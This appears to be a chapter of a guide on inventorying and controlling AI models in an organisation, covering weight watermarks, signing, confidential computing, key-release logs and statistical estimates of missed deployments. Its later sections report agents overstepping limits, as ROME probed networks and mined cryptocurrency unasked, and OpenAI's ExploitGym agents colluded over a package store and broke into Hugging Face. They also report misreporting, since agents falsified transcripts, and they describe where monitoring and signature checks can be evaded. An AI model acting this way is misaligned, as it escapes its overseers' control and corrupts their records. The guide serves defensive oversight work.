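At least two developers have said publicly that they mark their weights. One is Mistral, whose leaked model Miqu appeared on Hugging Face in January 2024. According to VentureBeat's *Mistral CEO confirms leak of new open source AI model*, chief executive Arthur Mensch said that an employee of an early-access customer had leaked a "quantised (and watermarked)" version of an old model. Mensch didn't say what sort of watermark it was or whether it had helped to identify the customer. Outsiders had already noticed that Miqu used the same prompt format as Mistral's models.

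The other developer is Sentient, which releases open models and wants their communities to own them. Its model card, *Dobby-Unhinged-Llama-3.3-70B*, states that the weights contain fingerprints to prove ownership and spot unauthorised use, and Sentient has published the software that adds them. The model's page on Hugging Face lists 44 merged models and six compressed versions derived from it, so it matters in practice whether the fingerprints survive merging. The card gives no example of the fingerprints exposing an unauthorised copy.

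A developer that marks its weights has good reason to keep that secret, so the practice may be more common than these two cases suggest. The group should still ask its suppliers whether they mark theirs. If an outside developer gives the insurer a marked model, the contract should state what the mark identifies and what happens if a copy leaks.

### Using marks in an inventory

A mark identifies only the models that an organisation has marked. It would not help the insurer recognise the copy of Heron 70B that the pricing analyst downloaded from Hugging Face, or most other models that staff start without permission, because these are usually public.

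The insurer could add its own mark to Heron by fine-tuning the approved copy. If a compressed version then turned up on a laptop, the mark could help the insurer tell whether that version came from its own storage or from the public download. This would be worth doing mainly if the insurer had also trained Heron on confidential claims.

A mark also doesn't show where a copy is running. Someone first has to find a suspected copy, by scanning files or the network or by noticing an unexplained GPU, and then get enough access to check it. An agent that copied the group's weights to another machine would copy the mark too, but nobody could read it until they found that machine.

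Trying a key on one layer takes very little computing, so the group could do this for every weights file a scanner finds that isn't on the register. It should use secret questions more sparingly, because an operator who logs requests may recognise a repeated question and block it. The group should use different questions for different services and hold some back in case of a dispute.

If a service doesn't show the mark, it may be running an unrelated model or a copy from which somebody has removed the mark. The group should then compare the weights directly if it has access to them.

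## Allowing only registered models to run

The methods described so far detect models that are already running, and each misses some. An organisation can instead require models to be registered before they run. It encrypts its model weights and gives the key only to approved software on approved machines.

Heron 70B is public, so encrypting the insurer's copy would achieve little. But if the insurer fine-tunes Heron on confidential claims files, only the insurer has the resulting weights, and it can control each start of the fine-tuned model in five steps.

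1. The model's owner encrypts the finished weights, signs the encrypted files and puts the decryption key in a key service.
2. When someone asks the cluster to start a copy, Kubernetes checks the signatures and blocks anything unsigned.
3. The machine's processor and GPU produce attestations of the software they have loaded.
4. The key service compares the attestations with a list of approved software and, if they match, releases the key.
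5. The serving software decrypts the weights in protected memory and starts answering requests.

NVIDIA's *Architecture Summary* describes a design of this kind, in which cluster operators can schedule and restart the model but can't read it. The 140 gigabytes of model files are encrypted, so a copy is useless without the key.

### Signing the weights

The owner of a private key uses it to create a digital signature, which anyone can check with the matching public key. *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) describes a format that covers a whole model with one signature. The signing program lists all the model's files with their hashes, signs the list and saves the signature in a separate file, so the model doesn't change. To verify the model, another program checks the signature on the list, recalculates the hashes and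 compares them with those on the list.

*Signing ML Artifacts* (2025), a paper by the industry group Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), recommends this format. To save time, a program can hash several files, or several parts of a very large file, at once. CoSAI advises verifying a model right after downloading it and again just before loading it, since somebody could change the files in between. An intruder who steals a private key can sign anything, so CoSAI also describes certificates that expire soon after the owner signs.

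A valid signature shows who signed the files and that nobody has changed them since. It doesn't show that the model works well or that the insurer's risk team has approved it. The insurer should add its own signature on approval, and its cluster should run only models that carry that signature. Each fine-tuned or compressed version needs a new signature, which can refer to the parent model's signature to record the lineage.

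Few AI models are signed. Developers routinely sign container images but "almost never" AI models, according to the summary of a June 2026 DevConf.CZ talk, *No Unsigned Models in My Cluster*. NVIDIA is an exception, and has signed all the models it publishes in its own catalogue since March 2025, according to its *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models*. However, its serving software automatically checks only that the files downloaded correctly, and its *Model Signature Verification* leaves customers to verify the signature as a separate step.

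### Blocking unsigned models at the start

Engineers at the payments company Block point out that Kubernetes doesn't check where software came from unless somebody adds a rule. Sigstore's *Trusting AI Models in Kubernetes* introduces a tool that adds such a check for models. When someone creates a pod (a group of one or more containers), the tool inserts a small container that runs first and verifies the model's signature. If verification fails, the main program never starts.

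The tool checks only pods that carry a particular label, and whoever creates the pod adds the label. This is enough to catch a corrupted file, but it doesn't make registration compulsory. To do that, the insurer needs another rule that rejects pods without the label. The rule can't apply to every pod, because some, such as those running databases, have no model to sign. The insurer could apply it to every pod that requests a GPU, but it would miss small models running on ordinary processors. Sigstore described its tool as alpha software, meaning an early version, and was still planning to have it reject unsigned models before Kubernetes accepts the pod. Red Hat now lists the tool in its product catalogue.

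General-purpose programs are a bigger problem because a signature on the program doesn't verify the weights it loads later. The insurer may have signed its vLLM image, but vLLM will load whatever model its settings specify, and a programming notebook will run whatever code a researcher types.

One option is to put the check in the program that loads the weights. Nathanson, Lee and colleagues built such a loader for a compressed version of the open model GPT-OSS-20B (*AI Bill of Materials and Beyond*, 2025). It accepted only file formats that can't contain runnable code, compared the hash of each piece of the model with the expected one, and wrote a signed record of its decisions. It blocked a file in an unsafe format and a piece with one byte altered, but these were the only attacks tested, and both were of the kind it was built to stop. The insurer could approve only serving software that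 has a loader like this, and cut GPU pods off from the internet so that they can't download anything else.

### Attestation and key release

Confidential computing lets a processor run a virtual machine in encrypted memory that the machine's administrators can't read. Recent NVIDIA GPUs have a matching mode. As the virtual machine starts, the hardware hashes the software it loads and signs the hashes in an attestation, using a key that traces back to the manufacturer. A verifier checks the signatures and compares the hashes with the approved values. It also checks that the attestation contains a random number it has just sent, so that nobody can reuse an old attestation.

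The key service then either releases or withholds the key. Trustee, the software that NVIDIA documents for this job, rejects any request without valid hardware evidence by default.

The attestation usually covers the serving software but not the weights, which arrive later, so the evidence that a machine is running a particular model is indirect. The claims model's key decrypts only the claims model, so if approved software on a machine requested and received that key, that is evidence that the machine is running the claims model.

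NVIDIA's *Trust & Threat Model* assigns the policy for releasing keys to people who don't run the cluster. The cluster's administrators can delete a pod or disconnect a machine, but they can't obtain the keys by ordinary means. In a small company, the same engineers may do both jobs, in which case the separation has no practical effect.

### Counting models from the key service's log

NVIDIA's *Appendix C. Component Responsibilities and Interfaces* calls for a record of every key release, refusal and error, with the key's identity, a request number and the policy version. The claims model can't start without its key, so the insurer can count authorised loads by counting key releases, without scanning any machines.

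The log of key releases doesn't directly show how many instances are running now. If the claims model runs four instances by day and one at night, the key service releases three keys each morning, or 1,095 a year, although no more than four instances ever run at once. The insurer has to use the cluster's own records to find out when instances stopped. Other ordinary events also make the number of keys released differ from the number of instances running.

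| What happens | Keys released | Instances running |
|---|---|---|
| A start fails and the software tries again | 2 | 1 |
| One instance is spread over two machines | 2 | 1 |
| An approved program starts two instances with one key | 1 | 2 |
| Someone runs an unencrypted copy | 0 | 1 |

The cases in the top two rows are harmless once the insurer matches each release to a machine and a process. In the other cases, the log shows fewer copies than are running.

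To prevent reuse, the approved software must load only one instance each time the key is released, discard the key afterwards and have no way to send it elsewhere. The hardware can show that the software is the version the insurer approved, but it can't enforce these rules, so someone has to read the code carefully before approval. NVIDIA lists a malicious program supplied by the model's own developer among the threats its design doesn't cover.

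The log must also be complete. Anyone who controls the key service could release a key without recording it or delete the entry later. Numbering the entries and sending each one straight to a separate system would reveal deletions, but not releases that were never recorded. The insurer can look for unrecorded releases by comparing the log with the cluster's list of running pods.

A refusal in the log shows that someone tried to start the model on the wrong machine or with altered software, which a count of running models would not reveal. In an emergency, the security team can also tell the key service to refuse all requests, so that no new copy starts while staff shut down the existing ones. Copies that are already running don't need the key again, so they will continue until someone stops them. However, if the key service fails at seven in the morning, no new copies can start and the claims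 staff have to share one instance.

### Keeping every copy in one place

The remaining condition, that no unencrypted copies exist, is the hardest to meet. Training produces unencrypted weights, engineers save copies during training, and backup software copies these along with other files.

The US think tank RAND interviewed 32 experts for its 2024 report on protecting the weights of the most capable models. The second of the report's five security levels is meant to stop most opportunistic professional attackers. At that level, RAND advised developers to move all copies of their weights to a few monitored systems with controlled access, because many other protections depend on this. The experts disagreed about how many people should have access. Some thought weights couldn't be secure unless the number fell to the low tens, while others called such a cut unnecessary or unworkable. As a partial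 solution, RAND suggested letting staff use the weights through software that doesn't let them copy the files.

The experts overwhelmingly agreed that confidential computing was the next step, but RAND judged it "not production-ready" in mid-2024. Anthropic has since written, in *Confidential Inference via Trusted Virtual Machines*, that it was "researching and building" such technology, partly to protect its weights. *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), by Pattern Labs and Anthropic, sets out design principles. Neither establishes that Claude runs this way. Cohere's *Confidential Computing Primer* states that one of the company's products, Model Vault Encrypted, answers requests inside confidential virtual machines. Even if a developer protects the copies that serve customers, unprotected copies may still exist on research machines.

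### How much slower models run

Confidential computing slows models down because the CPU and GPU have to encrypt the data they send each other. How much it slows them depends mostly on the workload and how well engineers have tuned the software.

| GPU and work | Loss of speed | Source |
|---|---|---|
| B200, answering requests, tuned software | 1–3% | Asad and Grunseid |
| B200, answering requests, standard software | 30–40% | Asad and Grunseid |
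| Eight B200s, training | 10–13% | Asad and Grunseid |
| H100, answering requests at a steady rate | 15–17% | Wang and colleagues |
| H100, repeatedly swapping models | 31–41% | Martínez Ibarra and colleagues |

Asad and Grunseid (2026) reported the B200 figures in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, after running the same models on the same machine with protection on and off. They traced much of the slowdown to the instructions that the processor sends to the GPU. Each instruction took 15.7 microseconds with protection on and 3.45 with it off. In an artificial test that needed about 181 instructions per step, protection made each step take 2.41 times as long. When they bundled the instructions into one, protection added only 4 per cent to the step's duration. Asad and Grunseid work for Confidential.ai, which presumably benefits from low figures, but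 they published the high ones too.

Wang, Waqas and Smith (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX*, tested two models on the older H100. Confidential computing reduced output by 15.0 and 17.5 per cent relative to normal speed. They report the gaps as 17.7 and 21.1 per cent because they divide by the slower speed. They suggest starting with 15 to 25 per cent extra capacity. Martínez Ibarra, Stephen and colleagues (2025), in *Performance of Confidential Computing GPUs*, repeatedly swapped different models in and out of one H100's memory, and the unprotected machine did 45 to 70 per cent more work than the protected one.

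For the insurer's claims model, which runs all day on stable software, the overhead could be as low as a few per cent. Product support is still incomplete, though. NVIDIA's *Release Notes* list the B200 as supported, but Red Hat still offers GPU attestation in its version of Kubernetes only as a preview.

### Linking the evidence to the register

A key release identifies a model but doesn't show where it came from. Some research systems record this in an AI bill of materials (AI-BOM) that others can verify. In *AIBoMGen*, Vandendriessche, Thijsman and colleagues (2026) built a training platform that monitors each job, hashes its data, settings and finished model, and signs the resulting AI-BOM. Users can't skip these steps because the platform carries them out rather than the user's code.

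AIBoMGen uses a standard AI-BOM format but no hardware attestation, so its users have to trust whoever runs the platform. Vandendriessche and colleagues also review three systems that use hardware attestation. Atlas records training and inference from inside protected virtual machines, Laminator produces attested descriptions of a model's properties, and AICert ties the finished weights to the training data and the state of the machine. Most such systems write their results in their own formats, which the insurer's register couldn't read without conversion.

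Radanliev, Santos and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising Artificial Intelligence Bills of Materials (AIBOMs) for Verifiable AI Provenance*, come closer to an inventory of running models. Their software detects when a program loads a model, records the file's hash and links the program's results to the AI-BOM. They tested it without hardware attestation, in a simulated research environment, on a model that predicts cancer outcomes and is far smaller than Heron.

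### Researchers with hundreds of short experiments

Suppose a research team at the insurer's parent group fine-tunes 200 variants of a model a day and deletes most of them by evening. Each variant is a new set of weights that needs a signature and an entry in the register. AIBoMGen took about 0.4 seconds to produce each AI-BOM, so 200 would take about 80 seconds. If a person spent five minutes approving each variant, a day's variants would take nearly 17 hours. The group should approve the project once, with an owner, a limit on GPU-hours and an end date, and let software sign and register the variants.

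Restrictions on code would hinder researchers more than the paperwork would. AIBoMGen prevents tampering by blocking all custom code, and it offers only a few approved kinds of training. Its developers acknowledge the trade-off, but these restrictions rule out most of the work for people whose job is to write new training code.

Confidential computing is also poorly suited to short experiments. The low figures for the B200 depend on tuning, and researchers won't usually tune a program that runs for ten minutes, so they will probably see something closer to 30 or 40 per cent. The encrypted link carries about 10 gigabytes a second to each GPU, so copying all of Heron to one B200 takes at least 14 seconds each time. Asad and Grunseid didn't measure how long the virtual machine and the attestation take to start, which could matter most for a short job. Protected mode also turns off the detailed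 timing tools that researchers use to find out why their code is slow.

A sensible compromise is to run two clusters. The production cluster would enforce the whole chain. The research cluster would register jobs automatically and allow any code, but hold no sensitive weights. A model could move from research to production only with the risk team's signature. Researchers who needed a sensitive model could query it through a restricted interface of the kind RAND suggested. The research cluster would still need all the scans and GPU accounts that the production cluster could partly do without.

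### Models and people outside the scheme

None of this affects the copy of Heron on the pricing analyst's rented machine. The weights aren't encrypted, the machine doesn't belong to the cluster, and vLLM never contacts the key service. The same goes for a programmer's laptop and for models that an outside company hosts. The log could be perfectly accurate about the claims model and still omit all of these. Most companies mainly run public models, so the log would miss a large part of what they want to find.

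Administrators can also change the rules. Someone with full control of the cluster can switch off the signature check, and someone who controls the key service can add an altered program to the approved list. The altered program would then receive the key as normal, and its log entry would look like any other. The insurer should require two people to approve any change to these rules and keep the record of changes where neither can edit it. Agents need the same limits, so an agent that can start jobs shouldn't also be able to decide which jobs Kubernetes accepts.

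The threats that NVIDIA says its design doesn't cover include a compromised administrator of the key service, physical attacks, and side channels, which leak secrets through clues such as timing. *Hardware-rooted attestation for AI-agent evidence* (2026) notes that hardware attestation "moves the trust question rather than dissolving it". The insurer also has to trust the chipmakers and whoever runs the verifier.

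## Testing what the inventory misses, including hidden deployments

A search's results do not show how many models it missed. An organisation can estimate that number by comparing the results with those of a different search, or by planting models of its own and counting how many the search finds.

### Comparing two searches

Suppose the insurer's parent group looks for running models in two ways during the same week. Staff find 120 models by scanning files and 90 by scanning the internal network. They check every result, discard the false alarms, and find that 72 models are on both lists.

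The file scan therefore found 72 of the 90 models on the network list, or 80 per cent. If it also found 80 per cent of all the models that were running, its 120 models are 80 per cent of the total, and the total is 150:

estimated total = 120 × 90 ÷ 72 = 150

The two scans together found 138 different models (120 + 90 − 72), so about 12 are missing.

Ecologists use this method to count animals. They mark the ones they catch, release them and see how many marked ones turn up in a second catch. Public health researchers do the same with lists of patients. *Coverage of the national surveillance system for human Salmonella infections, Belgium, 2016-2020* uses a version called Chapman's formula, which is less biased when the numbers are small:

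estimated total = (first list + 1) × (second list + 1) ÷ (number on both + 1) − 1

For the group, this gives 149.8, which is almost the same. For a small company whose two lists contain eight and six models, with three on both, it gives about 15 instead of 16.

Chance also affects how many models the lists share. A 95 per cent interval for the group's total runs from about 143 to 165, so 5 to 27 models could be missing.

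Clerical errors can affect the estimate as much as chance. If staff fail to match ten of the 72 models that appear on both lists, the estimated total rises to 174, and the estimated number missing from both lists rises from 12 to 26. This could easily happen if one scan records endpoints and the other records instances. A model that stops between the two scans can't appear on both lists, so it also inflates the estimate. The group should run the scans as close together as it can and match the results by host and process.

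### Models that both searches miss

Suppose another 20 models are running where neither scan can detect them. The scans still find 120 and 90 models, with 72 found by both, so the estimate is still 150, but the true total is 170.

The estimate can also be too low when some models are merely harder for both scans to find. In this example, half of the group's models run on servers and half on laptops that are often switched off.

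| | Servers | Laptops | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models running | 100 | 100 | 200 |
| Found by the file scan | 90 | 30 | 120 |
| Found by the network scan | 75 | 15 | 90 |
| Found by both, on average | 67.5 | 4.5 | 72 |

The totals in the bottom three rows are the same as before, so the formula again gives 150. But 200 models are running, and 62 are missing instead of 12. The estimate is too low even though the scans are independent within each group.

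Medical researchers have the same problem. *Dependence-robust confidence intervals for capture-recapture surveys* (2020) gives the example of cancer registries that compare death certificates with hospital records, both of which are more likely to include severe cases. *Performance of French medico-administrative databases in epidemiology of infectious diseases* warns that the hospital doctors who code a diagnosis often report it to the other source too. Either way, a patient on one list is more likely to be on the other, so the estimated total is too low.

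If each search tends to find what the other misses, the estimate is instead too high. In the extreme case, a scan of only laptops and a scan of only servers would have no models in common, so the simple formula would divide by zero.

More data of the same kind won't settle the matter. Aleshin-Guendel, Sadinle and Wakefield (2021) explain in *The Central Role of the Identifying Assumption in Population Size Estimation* that every such estimate depends on an assumption about the unseen cases that nobody can test with the lists alone. Two assumptions can fit the lists equally well and give totals that differ by any amount. They conclude that researchers who can't justify an assumption shouldn't publish an estimate.

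That is good advice for a count of war deaths, which is the case they study, but a security team has to decide whether to keep looking. It can do so with a range instead of a single figure. The measure it needs is the odds ratio, which compares the odds that the network scan finds a model when the file scan has found it with the odds when the file scan has missed it. Independent scans have an odds ratio of 1. For the group's figures,

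missing models = 12 × odds ratio

An odds ratio of 2 means 24 models are missing, and an odds ratio of 5 means 60. The laptop example has an odds ratio of about 5.2. If the group believes that both scans work poorly on the same machines, it should treat 150 as a rough minimum.

A third search can show whether there is a problem. Suppose the group also checks its records of large downloads from model-sharing sites and finds 60 per cent of the models on servers and 60 per cent of those on laptops, 120 in all. On average, 72 of these are also on the file list and 54 are on the network list. Comparing downloads with files gives an estimate of 120 × 120 ÷ 72, or 200, and comparing them with the network list gives 120 × 90 ÷ 54, also 200. The original pair gives 150, so the group would know that at least one of the three pairs is misleading.

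The French review strongly recommends using at least three sources, although only one of the studies it covers did so. Statisticians can also combine all three lists in one calculation, usually by assuming that any link between two of the searches is equally strong whether or not the third found the model. This assumption is weaker than full independence, but statisticians can't confirm it from the lists either, and a model hidden from all three searches would still not affect the result.

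The group should therefore choose searches that rely on different traces. Both k8s-aibom and a search for program names would miss a renamed program. A file scan and a reading of GPU memory rely on less similar traces, though neither would cover the machine the pricing analyst rented.

### Planting test models

The second method is to start harmless models and see whether the search finds them. If the group starts 30 and the search finds 27, the measured recall is 90 per cent. With only 30 tests, the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about 73 to 98 per cent.

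Even if the search found all 30 planted models, its true recall could be as low as about 90 per cent. To be confident that recall is above 99 per cent, the group would have to plant about 300 models and find every one.

The group should also work out recall separately for each kind of model. If ten of the 30 imitate mislabelled jobs and all three misses are among them, recall for that kind is 70 per cent, with an interval from about 35 to 93 per cent. The group should plant more models of that kind next time.

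A test with planted models measures recall only for models like the planted ones. The people who design the test may choose familiar software and machines they can easily reach, which are also the machines the scanners cover best. Comparing the scan's recall on planted models with its recall on the network list provides a partial check. The file scan found 80 per cent of the models on the network list and might find 90 per cent of the planted ones. With so few tests, that gap could be chance, but if it persisted over several rounds, it would probably mean that the planted models were easier to find than real ones.

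A useful test needs a few rules.

- Someone outside the search team approves each planted model and keeps a sealed list of where it runs.
- The searchers don't know when the test takes place, because they would look harder that week.
- Every planted model has an owner and an end date, so that it doesn't become a forgotten deployment itself.
- The models use no real customer data and have no access to other systems.
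- The person with the list records when each model started and when somebody noticed it.

The last rule also lets the group measure how long detection takes. A search that finds 90 per cent of planted models after two months would be adequate for correcting the register but too slow to be useful against an intruder.

Few organisations publish results from tests like these, but the idea is spreading. After its agents broke into Hugging Face, OpenAI announced it was adding automated probes that regularly test whether its controls work, along with decoys that raise an alarm when touched.

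### A hidden model inside an approved job

Averages are a poor guide to how a set of tools would handle one well-placed model, so it helps to follow an invented case. An eight-GPU machine in the group's cluster processes videos of damaged cars. The job is on the register, with an owner, a budget and a six-month approval. On a Monday morning, somebody with access to the job starts using one of its GPUs to run a compressed copy of the public version of Heron 70B. The other seven keep processing video.

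The table assumes that the group scans files every night and its internal network every week.

| Method | Would it raise an alarm? | Signal | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Review of the register | Only if the owner checks the job's output | About an eighth less video than expected | Up to six months |
| File scan | Yes, if it can read the disk | A weights file that isn't on the register | Up to a day |
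| k8s-aibom | No | None, because the settings describe video software | – |
| Network scan | Perhaps | A model server answers on the machine | Up to a week |
| Cloud audit logs | No | None, because the group owns the machine | – |
| GPU-hour balance | No | None, because both totals show 192 GPU-hours a day | – |
| Classifier that detects training | No | None, because the model only answers questions | – |
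| Probe on the GPU's power cable | Probably | Current typical of a model answering requests | Minutes |
| Fingerprint | Not by itself | Answers that match Heron's | Within hours of someone finding the endpoint |
| Watermark | No | None, because the public weights carry no mark of the group's | – |
| Signature check when weights load | Yes, if the job's software enforces it | Weights without the risk team's signature | Immediate |
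| Key service | No | None, because public weights need no key | – |

The two quickest methods are the ones fewest companies could use today. Gargiulo and Kulp demonstrated the power probe on one GPU in a laboratory, and a signature check works only if the group has restricted the job to software that performs the check. The group would therefore have to rely mainly on the nightly file scan. If the scan can't read the disk that holds the weights, the model could easily run until someone renews the approval.

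k8s-aibom, the GPU-hour balance and the register all rely on the job's description, so one false description hides a model from all three. Comparing any two of them would not reveal the model either, because it would be missing from both lists and the estimated total would not change.

The most promising remedy is to compare each finding with the purpose of the job. A weights file is normal on a machine that serves language models but odd on one that processes video, although some video software includes small models. The group should have the owner list these models when the job is approved, so that staff can recognise a 35-gigabyte weights file as an addition. It can then plant an authorised version of this deployment as a test and replace the guesses in the table with measurements.

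### The agent that mined cryptocurrency

A team at Alibaba had a similar experience while training ROME, a model designed to act as an agent. They used reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and receives rewards for success. The team's paper, *Let It Flow* (2025), describes how they discovered that ROME was doing more than its assigned tasks.

Alibaba Cloud's firewall flagged a burst of policy violations from the training servers. Some of the traffic probed the internal network, and some looked like cryptocurrency mining. The team first suspected a faulty setting or an outside intruder, but the violations kept returning at irregular times over several training runs.

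Staff then compared the firewall's timestamps with their system telemetry and the records of what the agent had done in training. The suspicious traffic consistently coincided with episodes in which the agent was using tools and running code, and the model's logs showed that the agent had started the actions responsible. Nobody had asked it to take these actions, and its tasks didn't require them. In the most striking case, the agent opened a connection from a cloud machine to an outside address, which could have let a remote computer send commands back to the machine. It also used some of the GPUs meant for training to mine cryptocurrency.

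The team writes that its first signal came from security telemetry, not from training curves, the charts researchers watch to see whether a model is improving. A register would have shown only an approved model in an approved training run. A GPU-hour balance would probably have missed the mining too, because it used GPUs already assigned to training. A classifier of GPU activity might have detected that some of those GPUs weren't training, but it's hard to say because the paper doesn't report how much computing the mining took.

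The firewall recorded the traffic regardless of how anyone had described the job. But it identified only the servers, and the team needed two more sets of records to connect the traffic to the agent. If the clocks on those systems had disagreed by a few hours, as they did on MIT's cluster, matching the records would have been much harder.

### Who noticed the Hugging Face break-in

The July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face produced more warnings, and staff acted on them more slowly. OpenAI was testing its models' hacking skills in an evaluation called ExploitGym. The agents had no direct internet access, but they could download software packages from an internal store, Artifactory. They used the store to post messages to each other and then to reach the internet.

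The table is based on the accounts of OpenAI and of Hugging Face, whose *Security incident disclosure* appeared on 16 July.

| Date | What raised the alarm | What staff did |
|---|---|---|
| 27 June | A security tool at OpenAI detected a sweep of network ports | Traced it to ExploitGym and let the run continue |
| 5 July | Monitoring raised an alert after heavy agent activity brought down the package store | Found an unauthorised user and other signs of a takeover, rebuilt the store and restarted evaluations on 7 July |
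| Week of 13 July | Hugging Face's monitoring software connected several suspicious signals | Removed the intruder and rebuilt the affected machines |
| 19 July | OpenAI's security tool detected unusual identity-related calls from the store's accounts | Began stopping ExploitGym about five and a half hours later |

In June, OpenAI's responders had already learned that the agents were using the store as a message board and as a way into other parts of the network, but the on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the run. OpenAI says that the leaders responsible for incident response still didn't appreciate the significance of the message board in early July. A better scanner would not have fixed this, because the detection had worked.

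Hugging Face found the intrusion with the help of language models that sort its security alerts. It could tell from its records that an autonomous system of agents was responsible, but its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) states that it didn't know which model the agents used. Fingerprinting methods need a model's weights or an endpoint to query, and the victim of an attack may have neither.

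OpenAI and Hugging Face identified the model by comparing evidence. On 20 July, OpenAI's staff found Hugging Face credentials among files that OpenAI's agents had stored on an outside service, and contacted Hugging Face. Hugging Face had already replaced two of those credentials and had found the address of OpenAI's package store during its own investigation.

METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents from 8 July. The roughly 1,200 supposedly isolated agents on the message board exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 joined the attack. An accurate register would have listed all these agents without showing what they were doing or that they were communicating.

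Records of what agents do can also be unreliable. METR found that agents had falsified parts of about 7 per cent of the transcripts it evaluated, for example by making it appear that they had run a different command, though all the falsification it saw was on a small scale. But OpenAI reports that none of the tampering attempts it observed affected the logs that its graders and monitors ultimately see. The two findings are hard to reconcile without knowing exactly which records each covers. A sensible precaution is to check an agent's transcript against a record the agent can't edit, such as a firewall log kept on another system.

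OpenAI also says that the system it now uses to monitor models' written reasoning would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. That is plausible, since many of the agents discussed their plans openly. But OpenAI expanded the system after the incident and knew what to look for, so this is weaker evidence than a test run without that knowledge.

An inventory would have helped more with the clean-up. On 20 July, OpenAI's responders shut down six pods and removed 22 administrator accounts that the models had created. Comparing the pods running with those declared could have revealed any without approval, if done often enough. By 23 July, staff reported that they had shut down every workload that used this family of research models. Six days later, they found another version of the model still running, with little traffic. They had missed it even though this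 was the company's most serious security incident and outside specialists were helping.

### What to do with an unlisted model

Most unlisted models will turn out to be forgotten chatbots or employees' experiments. But the security team can't tell that at first, and switching a model off destroys some of the evidence. The team should preserve the evidence, identify the model and find its owner before deciding whether to register it or stop it.

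**Preserving evidence** means recording what will disappear when the program ends. This includes the running process and the command that started it, the account, the open network connections and the contents of memory, which may hold the system prompt. The team should also copy and hash the weights, save the relevant logs before they expire, and store everything where the model and its account can't alter it. The copies may contain medical details or legal advice, so few people should have access to them.

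If the model might be doing harm, the team shouldn't wait. It can usually disconnect the machine from the network and leave the program running, which stops most of the damage and keeps the memory intact. Under a rule OpenAI has adopted for serious alerts from its new monitoring system, staff are supposed to pause the activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. A rule like this would have made it harder to let the June run continue. The insurer could adopt the same limit if somebody on duty at night has the authority to enforce it.

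Large incidents also produce more records than people can read. Hugging Face had more than 17,000 recorded events to analyse and first tried using commercial models. The models' safety filters blocked the requests because the logs were full of real attack commands. Staff switched to GLM-5.2, an open model, on their own machines, and finished in hours what they say would usually take days. Hugging Face advises other companies to have such a model ready before an incident. The model should be on the register so that the next scan doesn't report it as unlisted.

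The team can identify the model by its hash or a fingerprint. It should query the model only after saving the evidence, because new requests can push older ones out of memory and may alert whoever is running it. The model's identity affects how urgent the case is. A copy of the group's own confidential model needs attention right away, but a public model on a test machine can probably wait until morning.

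To find a model's owner, the team first checks the job scheduler, the bill and the account that started the process. These records may name someone whose credentials an intruder has stolen, so the team should phone that person instead of writing to an account the intruder might control. If an agent started the model, the team has to trace it back to the job that launched the agent and to whoever approved that job. The team should treat a model as unauthorised if nobody claims it within a set time, such as two working days.

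If the owner has a good reason for running the model, the risk team can approve it for a short period while the owner completes the register entry. Staff are more likely to declare their experiments if doing so usually leads to a form rather than a reprimand. The approval should cover what the model does as well as what it is, since the video job and ROME's training run both had approval for something else.

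Ending one process isn't enough to stop a model, because the scheduler may restart it and other instances may be running behind the same endpoint. The team also has to revoke the model's keys, remove any accounts or jobs it created, and search every machine for the same weights, including compressed and fine-tuned versions. OpenAI's experience with the leftover model suggests repeating that search a week later. OpenAI moved the remaining copies of the research model into restricted storage and began changing the encryption keys.

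The team should then work out how long the model had been running and which search ought to have found it. In the next round of tests, the team can plant a harmless model in the same place.
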